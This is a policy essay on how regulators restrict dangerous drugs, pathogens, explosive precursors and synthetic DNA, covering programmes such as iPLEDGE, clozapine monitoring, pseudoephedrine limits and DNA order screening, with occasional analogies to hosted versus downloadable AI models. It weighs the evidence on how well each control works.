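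Suppose a 24-year-old woman asks her dermatologist for the drug. The dermatologist must already be certified, which requires reading a guide and signing a form accepting the rules, and must renew the certification every year. At the first appointment, the dermatologist records that the patient could become pregnant, explains the risk and enrols her with a form that both of them sign. The patient takes a pregnancy test and chooses two forms of contraception or commits to abstinence.

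About a month later she takes a second test at a certified laboratory. It must come at least 19 days after the first and, if her periods are regular, during the first five days of a period. If the result is negative, the dermatologist enters it in the iPLEDGE system along with her methods of contraception. The patient logs in separately, enters her own methods and answers questions about the risk. If her main method does not match the one the dermatologist entered, the system will not authorise the prescription until they correct the mismatch.

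Next she goes to a certified pharmacy, which buys its isotretinoin from wholesalers that have agreed to supply only certified pharmacies. The pharmacist asks the system for a risk management authorization, a number it issues only when the doctor and patient have completed every step. She has seven days from the date of her pregnancy test to collect the capsules. The supply lasts at most 30 days and can't be refilled, so she repeats the test, counselling and questions each month. She takes further tests when treatment ends and a month later. A man doesn't need the pregnancy tests or contraception, and has 30 days to collect his prescription.

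A patient who misses the first seven-day window must wait until 19 days after her last test before taking another. Between 2017 and 2021, this lockout affected 15% to 20% of patients who could become pregnant and led to the detection of 12 pregnancies before treatment began. In November 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to drop the lockout and to let doctors accept home tests during treatment. Its own reviewers had advised against home tests because of reports that some patients faked the results.

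The authorization number was iPLEDGE's main improvement on its predecessor, SMART, because doctors cannot issue the number themselves. Under SMART, which began in late 2001, the doctor put a yellow sticker on the prescription to show that the patient had met the conditions, and the pharmacist looked for the sticker. A doctor could attach one without checking the conditions. Well over 90% of prescriptions had a sticker, but about 9% of the women who got one said they had not taken a pregnancy test. Abroms, Maibach and colleagues (2006), in *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, report that 34% of women at risk of pregnancy had not taken both of the required tests.

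Pharmacists rarely bypass the newer check. From 2017 to 2021 the programme confirmed between 0.6 and 2 cases of dispensing without a number for every 10,000 authorised prescriptions. But routing every prescription through one database creates a single point of failure. When a new contractor took over in December 2021, the transfer of user data went wrong, many doctors and patients could not access their accounts, and some patients had to interrupt their treatment.

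### Pregnancies before and after iPLEDGE

Good control at pharmacies did not clearly reduce the number of exposed pregnancies. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, followed 8,344 female patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organisation in California, from two years before the programme began to two years after, and confirmed each case from medical charts. Fetal exposures fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE.

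With only 29 exposures in the whole study, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated the risk under iPLEDGE at 0.76 times the earlier risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61. That range runs from a 64% fall to a 61% rise, so iPLEDGE may have reduced the risk by a useful amount, though the study rules out a near-total reduction.

Kaiser had already tried the central idea of iPLEDGE, withholding the drug until a pregnancy test comes back negative. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2011) found that more women took the tests as a result, but the rate of fetal exposure was 0.21% before the change and 0.23% after. Exposure most often occurred because patients had not used two methods of contraception.

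A test before treatment can stop a pregnant woman from starting isotretinoin, and iPLEDGE testing detected 20 to 48 pregnancies this way in each reporting period from 2017 to 2021. Once she has started the drug, a monthly test can only reveal that she has conceived. Steven Feldman, a dermatologist who argued the sceptical side in the debate that Abroms and colleagues opened, wrote that early detection does not prevent the birth defects, and worried that regular testing might make some patients careless. FDA figures support his first point. Women who became pregnant had taken isotretinoin for an average of 16 to 18 days of the pregnancy, and the drug can do harm in less time than that.

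The programme's check on contraception is also much weaker than its check on pregnancy. A laboratory tests for pregnancy, but the evidence of contraception is that a doctor and a patient entered the same answer. Even if both answer honestly, the patient can forget her pills a week later.

The manufacturers reported 0.6 to 0.9 pregnancies for every 1,000 women of reproductive potential who received the drug, a lower rate than Kaiser's. But they counted only pregnancies reported to the programme, whereas the Kaiser researchers reviewed the charts. The FDA concluded that iPLEDGE had met its goal of preventing fetal exposure, partly because the number of reported pregnancies had stayed steady at 182 to 189 in each period. This is weak evidence, since the number would also be steady if the programme had no effect.

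Canada has a voluntary programme with similar advice on tests and contraception, but no central check at the pharmacy. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces, who took 102,308 courses of the drug. The study found 186 to 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on how the researchers defined pregnancy. That is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, a range that includes the Kaiser rate under iPLEDGE.

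| Programme | How it enforced the rules | Pregnancies during treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy Prevention Program, US, from 1988 | Counselling and consent forms, no enforcement | 3.4, later 2.8, per 1,000 courses | Abroms and colleagues |
| SMART, Kaiser patients, 2004–06 | Sticker on the prescription | 3.11 per 1,000 courses | Shin and colleagues |
| iPLEDGE, Kaiser patients, 2006–08 | Central authorisation of each prescription | 2.67 per 1,000 courses | Shin and colleagues |
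| iPLEDGE, whole US, 2017–21 | Central authorisation of each prescription | 0.6–0.9 reported per 1,000 women treated | FDA |
| Voluntary programme, Canada | Consent forms and advice | 1.8–3.6 per 1,000 courses | *Using Natural Language Processing* |

The studies used different methods, so only the two Kaiser rows can be compared directly. No American group went without safeguards, because Roche warned against pregnancy from the day it launched the drug. Doctors also steer women who want a child towards other treatments, with or without a database. Most likely, the warnings and the tests before treatment prevent many exposures, while iPLEDGE's stricter enforcement has had an effect too small for these studies to detect. In 2011 the chair of an FDA advisory meeting said the programme might already have "maximized our ability to control people".

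### Drugs that stay in the clinic

Patients cannot take home esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has resisted other treatment. The drug can cause heavy sedation and a feeling of detachment from one's body or surroundings, and people may misuse it because it is a form of ketamine, an anaesthetic and party drug. Pharmacies supply it only to certified clinics and hospitals, where the patient uses the spray while a health professional watches. The patient then stays for at least two hours and until it is safe to leave, and must not drive until the next day.

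An esketamine patient gets the effect of the drug without holding a supply of it, much as a hosted AI model's customer gets answers without holding the weights. A certified clinic holds the supply, though, and the manufacturer still depends on the clinic's staff to follow the rules. Because patients have no leftover doses to take, sell or lend, this arrangement removes a problem that iPLEDGE cannot solve. In each reporting period, between one and eight of the iPLEDGE pregnancies involved women who had taken leftover capsules.

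Supervision works less well against harm that develops slowly. Natalizumab patients receive their infusions at certified centres, but the brain infection that led to the restrictions can appear long after an infusion. About 11 in 1,000 patients with all three known risk factors develop it, and one of those factors is more than two years of treatment. A nurse in the infusion room can deal with an allergic reaction, but the patient's doctor has to watch for the infection over months and years.

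Certification controls a take-home drug at the point of supply. It can establish that the doctor knows the risk, that a test was negative last week and that the patient has only a month's worth of capsules. The small quantity brings the patient back for another check. Between checks the patient is unsupervised, and anyone who finds the checks intolerable may look for another supplier. Abroms and colleagues noted in 2006 that people could already buy isotretinoin on the internet without a prescription.

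### Fentanyl and deliberate misuse

Few isotretinoin patients want to become pregnant during treatment, so their aims usually match the FDA's. Fast-acting fentanyl was a harder case. These lozenges, tablets and sprays deliver a strong opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose, and doctors are supposed to give them to cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body is not used to opioids. From 2012, a shared REMS required doctors and pharmacies to enrol, and doctors to sign an agreement with each patient. It did not require pharmacists to see evidence that the patient could tolerate opioids.

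In 2019 the medical journal *JAMA* published a review of the manufacturers' reports on the programme, which researchers had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The review found that many patients without opioid tolerance had received the drugs. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that the review also found that 34% of prescribers surveyed five years into the programme had prescribed the products inappropriately. A more favourable study of Medicare patients, which the paper also cites, found a sustained fall from 2010 to 2014 in the share of prescriptions that went to people with no known tolerance. Both findings can be true, since the share could fall and still be far too high.

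The fentanyl programme had certified doctors without checking the most important fact about each patient, whether they were opioid-tolerant. In December 2020 the FDA changed the rules so that doctors must document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies must verify it. This brought the programme closer to iPLEDGE, which 14 years earlier had similarly moved from relying on the doctor's assurance to checking each prescription.

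A manufacturer can also have reasons to undermine its own programme. Executives of Insys, which made a fentanyl spray, bribed doctors to prescribe more of it while the REMS was in force, and a Boston jury convicted the company's founder and four colleagues of racketeering in 2019. Those doctors had been certified as familiar with the rules, but this did not guarantee that they would follow them when offered bribes.

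Most of the REMS record provides little evidence about people who intend harm. In Huynh and colleagues' sample, misuse, abuse or self-injection was the named risk in only four of the 23 programmes. The rest dealt mainly with side effects such as liver damage, severe allergic reactions and loss of sight. Two of the four covered sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy medicine that is chemically the same as the illegal drug GHB. Doctors screen patients for substance abuse, one central pharmacy posts all of the medicine, and an adult has to sign for each delivery. Using a single pharmacy makes it hard to collect prescriptions from several doctors and fill them in different towns, but it cannot stop a patient from selling a bottle after it is delivered.

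The record of these programmes is therefore only partly relevant to AI systems that an attacker might deliberately misuse. It is good evidence about whether professionals complete required steps, and about what happens when a regulator accepts a signature instead of a check. It is much weaker evidence about how well vetting keeps out people willing to lie, because most patients in these programmes have no reason to lie.

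### Few programmes measure health

In 2013 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, reviewed 49 programmes. The FDA had found that only seven met all their goals. Many of the manufacturers' reports lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and the inspector general concluded that the FDA did not have the data to tell whether the programmes made drugs safer.

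Later programmes have not entirely fixed this. Huynh and colleagues reviewed 674 measures that manufacturers had to report and found that they focused more on how the programme was running, such as how many pharmacies had enrolled, than on whether patients came to harm. Enrolment figures are easy to collect because the database produces them automatically. To find out whether fewer patients went blind, researchers would have to follow them for years and compare them with similar patients taking the drug outside the programme, which they can't do if everyone who takes it must enrol.

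Independent studies have produced mixed results. Sarpatwari and colleagues cite a review of the programme for long-acting opioids, which found that only 28% of prescribers took the optional training between 2012 and 2016. Opioid overdoses among Medicaid patients fell after the programme began, but the researchers could not separate its effect from those of other efforts against overdoses. Doctors prescribed eltrombopag, a drug for low platelet counts, for fewer unapproved uses while its programme was in force. A programme for two anaemia drugs did not change how often doctors started patients on them without good evidence.

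Toyserkani and colleagues, two of whom work at the FDA, describe the agency's answer, a 2024 draft guide that asks manufacturers to explain, before the programme starts, how each requirement is supposed to reduce harm. They compare it to the plan for a clinical trial. By explaining why a monthly form should prevent an injury, a manufacturer also establishes what evidence would show that the form is useless.

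### What doctors and patients put up with

Sarpatwari and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed natalizumab, vigabatrin, sodium oxybate or riociguat, a lung drug that causes birth defects. Most understood the rules but thought the rules had little effect on their practice, because they would have given the same warnings and ordered the same tests anyway. Some complained about paperwork that did not connect to their electronic records. One natalizumab prescriber pointed out that the forms record that a test took place but not whether it was done properly.

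These may have been the doctors who least needed the programmes. Twenty-eight of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, where specialists see many patients with rare diseases. Several thought the rules would be more useful to a community doctor who sees one or two such patients a year. But one riociguat prescriber admitted that his team would probably be a little less careful without the monthly reminder.

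Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*, interviewed 63 patients and caregivers about the same four drugs. Of these, 34 (54%) had found the drug hard to get for reasons unrelated to insurance. One riociguat patient needed almost a month to complete the forms and find a certified pharmacist. Some natalizumab patients had to travel to a certified infusion centre because their nearest centre had not enrolled. Fifteen people (24%) called the rules excessive, though many others found them reassuring. Twenty (32%) believed the programme existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor.

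The interviews probably understate the burden, because the researchers recruited only people who had taken one of the drugs or cared for someone who had. This excluded patients who gave up at the enrolment form or whose doctors chose a different drug to avoid it, and those patients are the most important group for judging whether a restriction is too burdensome.

### Clozapine and the decision to stop

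Clozapine helps people with schizophrenia when other antipsychotics have failed, and it reduces suicidal behaviour. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a very low count of the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required pharmacies to have a recent blood count for each patient before dispensing it. The standard schedule was a test every week for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month for the rest of treatment.

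At first each manufacturer of clozapine kept its own registry of patients. The FDA replaced these registries with one shared programme in September 2015, but problems with the new system forced it to extend the certification deadlines within two months. By 2023 the agency had been choosing not to enforce parts of the programme for some time. It began a full review that September, according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025).

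The review examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now knew more about it, and how reliably they ordered the blood tests. The FDA worked with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and used its own Sentinel system, which analyses medical and insurance records. The studies, which together covered 20 years of data, found that the risk was greatest in about the first 18 weeks but never disappeared. Doctors understood the risk much better than in 1989, and medical training and hospital routines by then included the tests.

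On November 19, 2024, two advisory committees met jointly and voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirement to document blood counts was no longer necessary. The members still wanted doctors to do the counts. Patients and caregivers told the committees that the rules sometimes kept people from getting clozapine. In February 2025 the FDA said it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, which formally ended on June 13.

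FDA (2025) argued that the programme now added less to what doctors would do without it, not that clozapine had become safe. The label still carries the agency's most prominent warning, and doctors should still order the blood tests. Under the old rule, a severely ill patient who missed a test could lose access to the only drug that worked. By 2025 the agency judged that a label and ordinary medical practice could manage the risk without that threat.

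Those three review questions would make a good test for ending almost any restriction, but the law sets no date by which the FDA must ask them. The U.S. Code requires manufacturers to assess each programme after 18 months, three years and in the seventh year. A manufacturer can propose removing a condition at any time, and the FDA can order it to do so. But a programme does not expire automatically, even if nobody can show that it works. Clozapine patients were subject to compulsory reporting for 36 years, and the evidence that led to its removal came from studies the FDA could have commissioned much earlier.

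The agency has sometimes moved faster. Starting in 2011, it released 145 drugs from the 222 programmes it had authorised, according to Worthy, to concentrate on the most dangerous ones. In June 2025 it ended the programmes for CAR-T cell therapies, which reprogram a patient's own immune cells to attack blood cancers. Since the first approval in 2017, only certified hospitals with the right antidote at hand had been able to give these therapies, because the treated cells can set off a dangerous immune reaction or damage the nervous system. The FDA decided that cancer specialists had learned to recognise and treat these reactions. It kept the warnings on the label but cut the time that patients must stay near the hospital from four weeks to two, which made the therapies more practical for people who live far from a large cancer centre.

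Relaxing a rule for a while can also show whether it is needed, if someone collects the data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA let isotretinoin patients take their pregnancy tests at home, and the number of reported pregnancies stayed about the same. But nobody recorded how many patients used home tests, or whether those who became pregnant had used them, so the agency could learn little from three years of the looser rule.

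Better data may not settle the matter when people disagree about more than safety. Mifepristone, one of two drugs used in most medical abortions, has had a REMS since 2011. Patients once had to collect it in person from a certified provider, but the FDA stopped enforcing that rule in 2021 and formally dropped it in January 2023. Certified pharmacies can now post the drug to patients, but prescribers still need certification and patients still sign an agreement. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by anti-abortion doctors because they lacked standing. In September 2025 the FDA told Republican state attorneys general that it was reviewing the programme. The next month Louisiana sued to bring back in-person dispensing, and a federal judge in Hawaii ruled that the FDA had not properly justified the remaining restrictions.

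## Licensing buyers and screening orders: chemicals, pathogens and synthetic DNA

Lawmakers wrote the controls on pathogens, explosive ingredients and synthetic DNA mainly to stop buyers who intend harm and hide it. Such buyers are rare in the FDA's programmes. How strict the controls can be depends largely on how many honest buyers there are. A government can license buyers one by one when they are a few hundred laboratories, but not when they are everyone who needs a decongestant.

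### Licences to hold dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail from an American supplier, though he had no research need for them. No federal law stopped a private person from owning them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The next year Congress ordered controls on shipments of dangerous microbes. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress required laboratories to register even to possess such microbes.

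The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen bacteria, viruses and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory's registration lists the agents it may hold, the rooms where it may keep them and the work it may do. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and terrorism records before they get access. The law bars some people, such as fugitives and those with serious criminal convictions.

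Each laboratory also needs a responsible official, who must pass the same kind of check. Under the federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, this person must be physically present at the site and arrange an inspection of every registered room each year. A scientist who wants to send a sample to another laboratory needs the programme's approval first, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent. Both laboratories keep records of the transfer and must immediately report any theft, loss or accidental release.

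The Federal Select Agent Program also carried out 196 inspections in 2024, 53 of them jointly by both agencies. It had 8,902 active security risk assessments and denied access to 18 people. So few refusals could mean that dangerous people rarely apply, or that the checks rarely detect them. APHIS also publishes figures on thefts, losses, releases and transfers, so outsiders can see more of this system than of most REMS programmes.

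Licensing protects least against misuse by people who already hold a licence. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years at a US Army laboratory. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a job that required him to handle anthrax. In 2012 the programme added ongoing reliability checks for people who work with the most dangerous agents, because a clean criminal record is weak evidence of how someone will behave later.

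### Limits on what shops can sell

Pseudoephedrine is a common decongestant and an ingredient of illegal methamphetamine. In the early 2000s, American states began to restrict its sale. Most limited how many packages a customer could buy at once, some moved the medicine behind the counter, and others made buyers show identification and sign for it. Congress then set minimum restrictions nationwide in a law signed on March 9, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*. Shops must keep the medicine out of customers' reach and record each sale, and a customer can buy no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day.

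This rule lets almost anyone buy enough for a cold, but its cap makes it hard to buy enough for a drug laboratory. Pharmacists do not have to judge a customer's character. A cap suits a product that takes far larger quantities to misuse than to use normally. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, which moved the decision from the shop to a doctor. Every cold sufferer who wanted the medicine then had to spend extra time and money to get it.

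The European Union is stricter about chemicals that people can turn into explosives, many of which are also used in gardening, cleaning or hobbies. Under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, shops may not sell the restricted chemicals to the general public above set concentrations. Member states can license private buyers to obtain some of them at higher concentrations, up to a second limit. Before granting a licence, the authority must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer product would do, and the applicant's background, including any criminal record.

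Businesses and farmers can still buy the stronger products, but the seller has to check their identity, trade and intended use. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. A shop assistant may therefore notice a customer who cannot explain an order, even if that customer's papers are correct. It is hard to measure whether the regulation has prevented attacks, because bombings in Europe are too rare for a change in their number to mean much. Methamphetamine is a much better test of chemical controls, since the market is large and hospitals, courts and police laboratories hold records of it.

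### What precursor controls did to methamphetamine

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the ingredients, or precursors, for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used these sudden closures to study what happens when a government disrupts a drug market. They compared prices, hospital records, arrests and drug tests, mostly from California, before and after.

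The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50% and admissions for drug treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but the study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Prices returned to their old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had almost recovered within 18 months. New suppliers had replaced the two that the DEA closed. Even so, the intervention kept some people out of hospital, and a year or so of lower use is worth having if the intervention costs little. Finding and closing another pair of dominant suppliers every 18 months would be much harder to sustain, because the replacements may be smaller, more numerous or abroad.

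The retail rules of the following decade had a different effect. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013; final version 2014) compared states that had just restricted cold medicines with states that had not yet done so, which helps to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. The restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but the paper found no evidence that people consumed less of the drug.

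Both results make sense if the laboratories that closed were small ones. People who cooked methamphetamine at home from shop-bought medicine made little of it, while most of the supply came from large operations that did not buy their ingredients at a pharmacy. Whether the rules worked therefore depends on whether one counts laboratories or users. Having fewer home laboratories was still a benefit, because they catch fire, poison the children who live there and contaminate houses.

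Mississippi's 2010 prescription law produced a similar pattern. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a synthetic counterfactual, a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend before the law, and found no evidence that methamphetamine prices changed. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, because production may move out of state.

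As domestic methamphetamine production fell, Mexican organisations supplied a growing share of the American market. Mexico then restricted pseudoephedrine too, and the producers switched to recipes that do not need it. By the late 2010s the DEA was finding almost no pseudoephedrine-based methamphetamine in the samples it analysed, and the drug was purer and cheaper than before the retail limits on pseudoephedrine. Those limits still covered every American pharmacy, but the main producers no longer depended on pharmacy sales.

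### The lapse of chemical plant security rules

Controls on buyers do not help if someone can steal a dangerous chemical from the place that makes or stores it. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards for sites that hold large amounts of chemicals a terrorist might steal, release or use in a weapon. Companies reported what they held, and the department decided which sites were high-risk. About 3,200 sites had to write security plans, accept inspections and submit the names of people with access so that the government could check them against its list of suspected terrorists.

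Congress had authorised the programme only for limited periods, and the authority expired on July 28, 2023, after a single senator blocked a quick vote to extend it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer require security plans, inspect sites or check names for links to terrorism. Two years later, Congress had not restored these powers. CISA offers companies advice and visits through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. Federal rules on accidents, worker safety and ports still apply to many of the same sites, but they do not replace the security plans or the terrorism checks on staff.

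The clozapine programme lasted for decades with no deadline for its review, while the chemical security rules expired on a set date without any finding that the risk had fallen. An expiry date is meant to force a decision on renewal, but rules can lapse without one if the legislature runs out of time.

### Checking the customer and the DNA order

DNA carries information in a sequence of four chemical letters, and a laboratory can order a molecule with almost any sequence. A scientist uploads the sequence to a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to the scientist. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. In 2002 scientists in New York used it to make infectious poliovirus without a sample of the virus, which showed that controlling stored samples would not be enough.

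*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that some DNA synthesis companies were already screening orders voluntarily by the early 2000s, and that in 2009 five of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common procedure. Members ask for the customer's institution, address and contact details, and check the name against government lists of barred parties. Software compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public databases of known genes. If it finds a worrying match, a human expert approves the order, refuses it or asks for more information about the customer.

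A customer who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen also has to explain the intended use, and the company independently checks the customer's identity. Since 2017 members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. Members keep their records for eight years, the same time American prosecutors have to bring charges under the main law on possessing biological agents.

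A company that screens orders as well as customers can vet most buyers lightly and save its detailed questions for the few orders that could be dangerous. Someone buying the gene for a glowing jellyfish protein needs little vetting, but an order for part of a dangerous virus calls for more, even though a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to place it. Requiring a licence for every user of synthetic DNA would burden thousands of harmless projects. Audits and test purchases, including one by a British newspaper in 2006, have found gaps in this screening.

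Screening takes up a growing share of what a company earns from each DNA order, because the price of DNA has fallen steeply while the price of an expert's time has not. In July 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper method that compared orders with a fixed list and used no human reviewers. Critics objected that it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew it by September. The industry settled on the stricter method without a law that time, but a company that screens carefully still has to compete with any that do not.

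Newer software reduces part of the burden. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, automates the comparison. It encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences, so customers do not have to reveal commercial secrets and nobody can read the list. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which launched in 2024, also gives away screening software. A small company can therefore screen orders without building its own system, although it still needs someone who can judge flagged orders.

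### Buying a machine instead of ordering DNA

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so the buyer doesn't have to wait for a delivery and can keep its designs private. A company that sells DNA can check every sequence its customers order, but a company that sells synthesisers may deal with a customer only once. As in Shevlane's comparison, ordering DNA resembles using a hosted AI model, and owning a synthesiser resembles having a copy of the model.

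Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023) examined this change in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. They expected the machines to become much more capable within two to five years and urged manufacturers to vet buyers and screen what the machines make. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports the same worry, that buyers will move away from the central companies and their checks. It also points out that making a biological weapon would still be a difficult, multi-step process requiring extensive expertise, even with such a machine.

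Central suppliers may still keep much of their business. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* lists competition from them as one of the obstacles to wider use of the machines. A laboratory that needs DNA only occasionally has little reason to buy and maintain a synthesizer when it can order DNA by mail.

The manufacturer of a synthesiser can keep some control over the machine after selling it. In guidance issued in October 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services advised manufacturers to sell machines that can make dangerous sequences only to customers with a legitimate use for them. It also advised them to build screening into the machines, log what the machines make and keep track of who is using them. Epstein and colleagues report that people who commented on an earlier draft pointed out that manufacturers would have to follow each machine for its whole working life,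 including after a resale, which the draft did not explain how to do.

Supplies offer another point of control, because a synthesiser cannot work without fresh chemical reagents. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, surveyed eleven families of machines from nine vendors and found that all the easy-to-use machines able to make longer pieces of DNA run on proprietary supplies. A manufacturer can therefore check a customer again with each delivery, much as isotretinoin patients must return every 30 days under iPLEDGE. If it learns that a machine has gone to someone it would not have approved, it can stop the deliveries. The study was small, and this control lasts only as long as nobody else sells compatible supplies.

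The American policy of November 2026 goes further than the earlier guidance. A new synthesiser must run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The buyer owns the machine but needs permission for each job, just as a private Cybercab owner needs Tesla's software and service area for each trip. This makes owning a synthesiser more like having hosted access to an AI model than having an unrestricted copy of one.

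The policy applies only to new synthesisers, not to those already in laboratories, according to a Chinese news report (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require them to. Recalling machines this way is slow and expensive, but it is possible, because a laboratory that hands over its synthesiser no longer has one.

### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

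The United States published the world's first national guidance on DNA screening in 2010, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Both that guidance and a broader 2023 version were voluntary. In 2024, the Biden administration tied screening to research funding with a framework that told federally funded scientists that, starting on April 26, 2025, they should buy only from suppliers that stated they were following its rules.

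That system had barely started when President Donald Trump ordered, on May 5, 2025, a replacement with stronger enforcement within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026, and will not take full effect until October 2027. Until it was issued, researchers and suppliers had a framework that the government had promised to rewrite, and they did not know when the new one would come.

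The new policy mainly changes who checks the suppliers. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test screening services, while the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers could vouch for themselves under the 2024 framework. They must now screen every order of 50 or more chemical letters with a service that NIST has verified, check customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

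Penalties fall on the buyers. A researcher who uses an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against the whole institution. That gives a university a strong reason to control its own purchasing, which may be more effective than having a regulator monitor each laboratory.

But a funding condition applies only to recipients of the funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and private companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. NTI notes that a later administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on available funds. Many suppliers will probably screen every order because running two systems is inconvenient, but the policy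 does not require it.

Congress could close this gap. A bipartisan Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require screening by everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the department would have one year to write the rules. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The large American manufacturers also support a law. They have a commercial interest in one, since they already pay for screening and some of their competitors do not. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, favour mandatory rules but warn that these could entrench the biggest suppliers, which find compliance easiest.

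| | Current or proposed rule | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | National policy of November 2026 | Scientists with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Phased in until October 2027 |
| **United Kingdom** | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, though it covers suppliers, resellers, users and machine makers | Voluntary as of March 2026 |
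| **European Union** | Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023. It advises suppliers to verify every customer's identity, ask customers to update their details every 18 months and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. Suppliers face no penalty for ignoring the guidance and, unlike the United States, Britain has not tied research grants to its guidance.

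The European proposal would apply to the whole market, including private buyers. It covers benchtop machines as well as DNA, and would require member states to audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins report that fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. If the EU adopts the proposal in this form, it will have the strictest of the three systems, but each member state will have to find inspectors who understand the subject.

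Orders cross borders easily, so one country's rule can affect suppliers elsewhere. American customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a screening rule for everyone who sells to American customers could cover about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American business. China has no national screening policy, but BGI, one of its largest suppliers, has joined the consortium and says it screens. An international technical standard for screening appeared in 2024, but it does not bind any country, as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out, and adoption is uneven.

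### Materials run out and files do not

These controls rely on physical facts that do not hold for AI models. Methamphetamine producers used up their ingredients with each batch, so when the DEA closed two suppliers in 1995, the market ran short within weeks. Taking a model's weights off a website causes no such shortage, because copies people have already saved keep working.

A pharmacy can limit each customer to one packet of cold medicine because one packet is not much use to a drug producer. Nobody can sell a harmless amount of a model's weights, so a developer can ration use of its model only by hosting it.

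Most restricted materials are also much harder to make than another copy of an AI model, which costs almost nothing and needs only enough disk space. Someone who cannot buy a restricted pathogen or chemical needs equipment, skill and other ingredients to produce it, and each of these gives the authorities another chance to notice. Pathogens are a partial exception because a laboratory can grow more from one sample, but it still has to keep them alive, store them safely and move them in a physical container.

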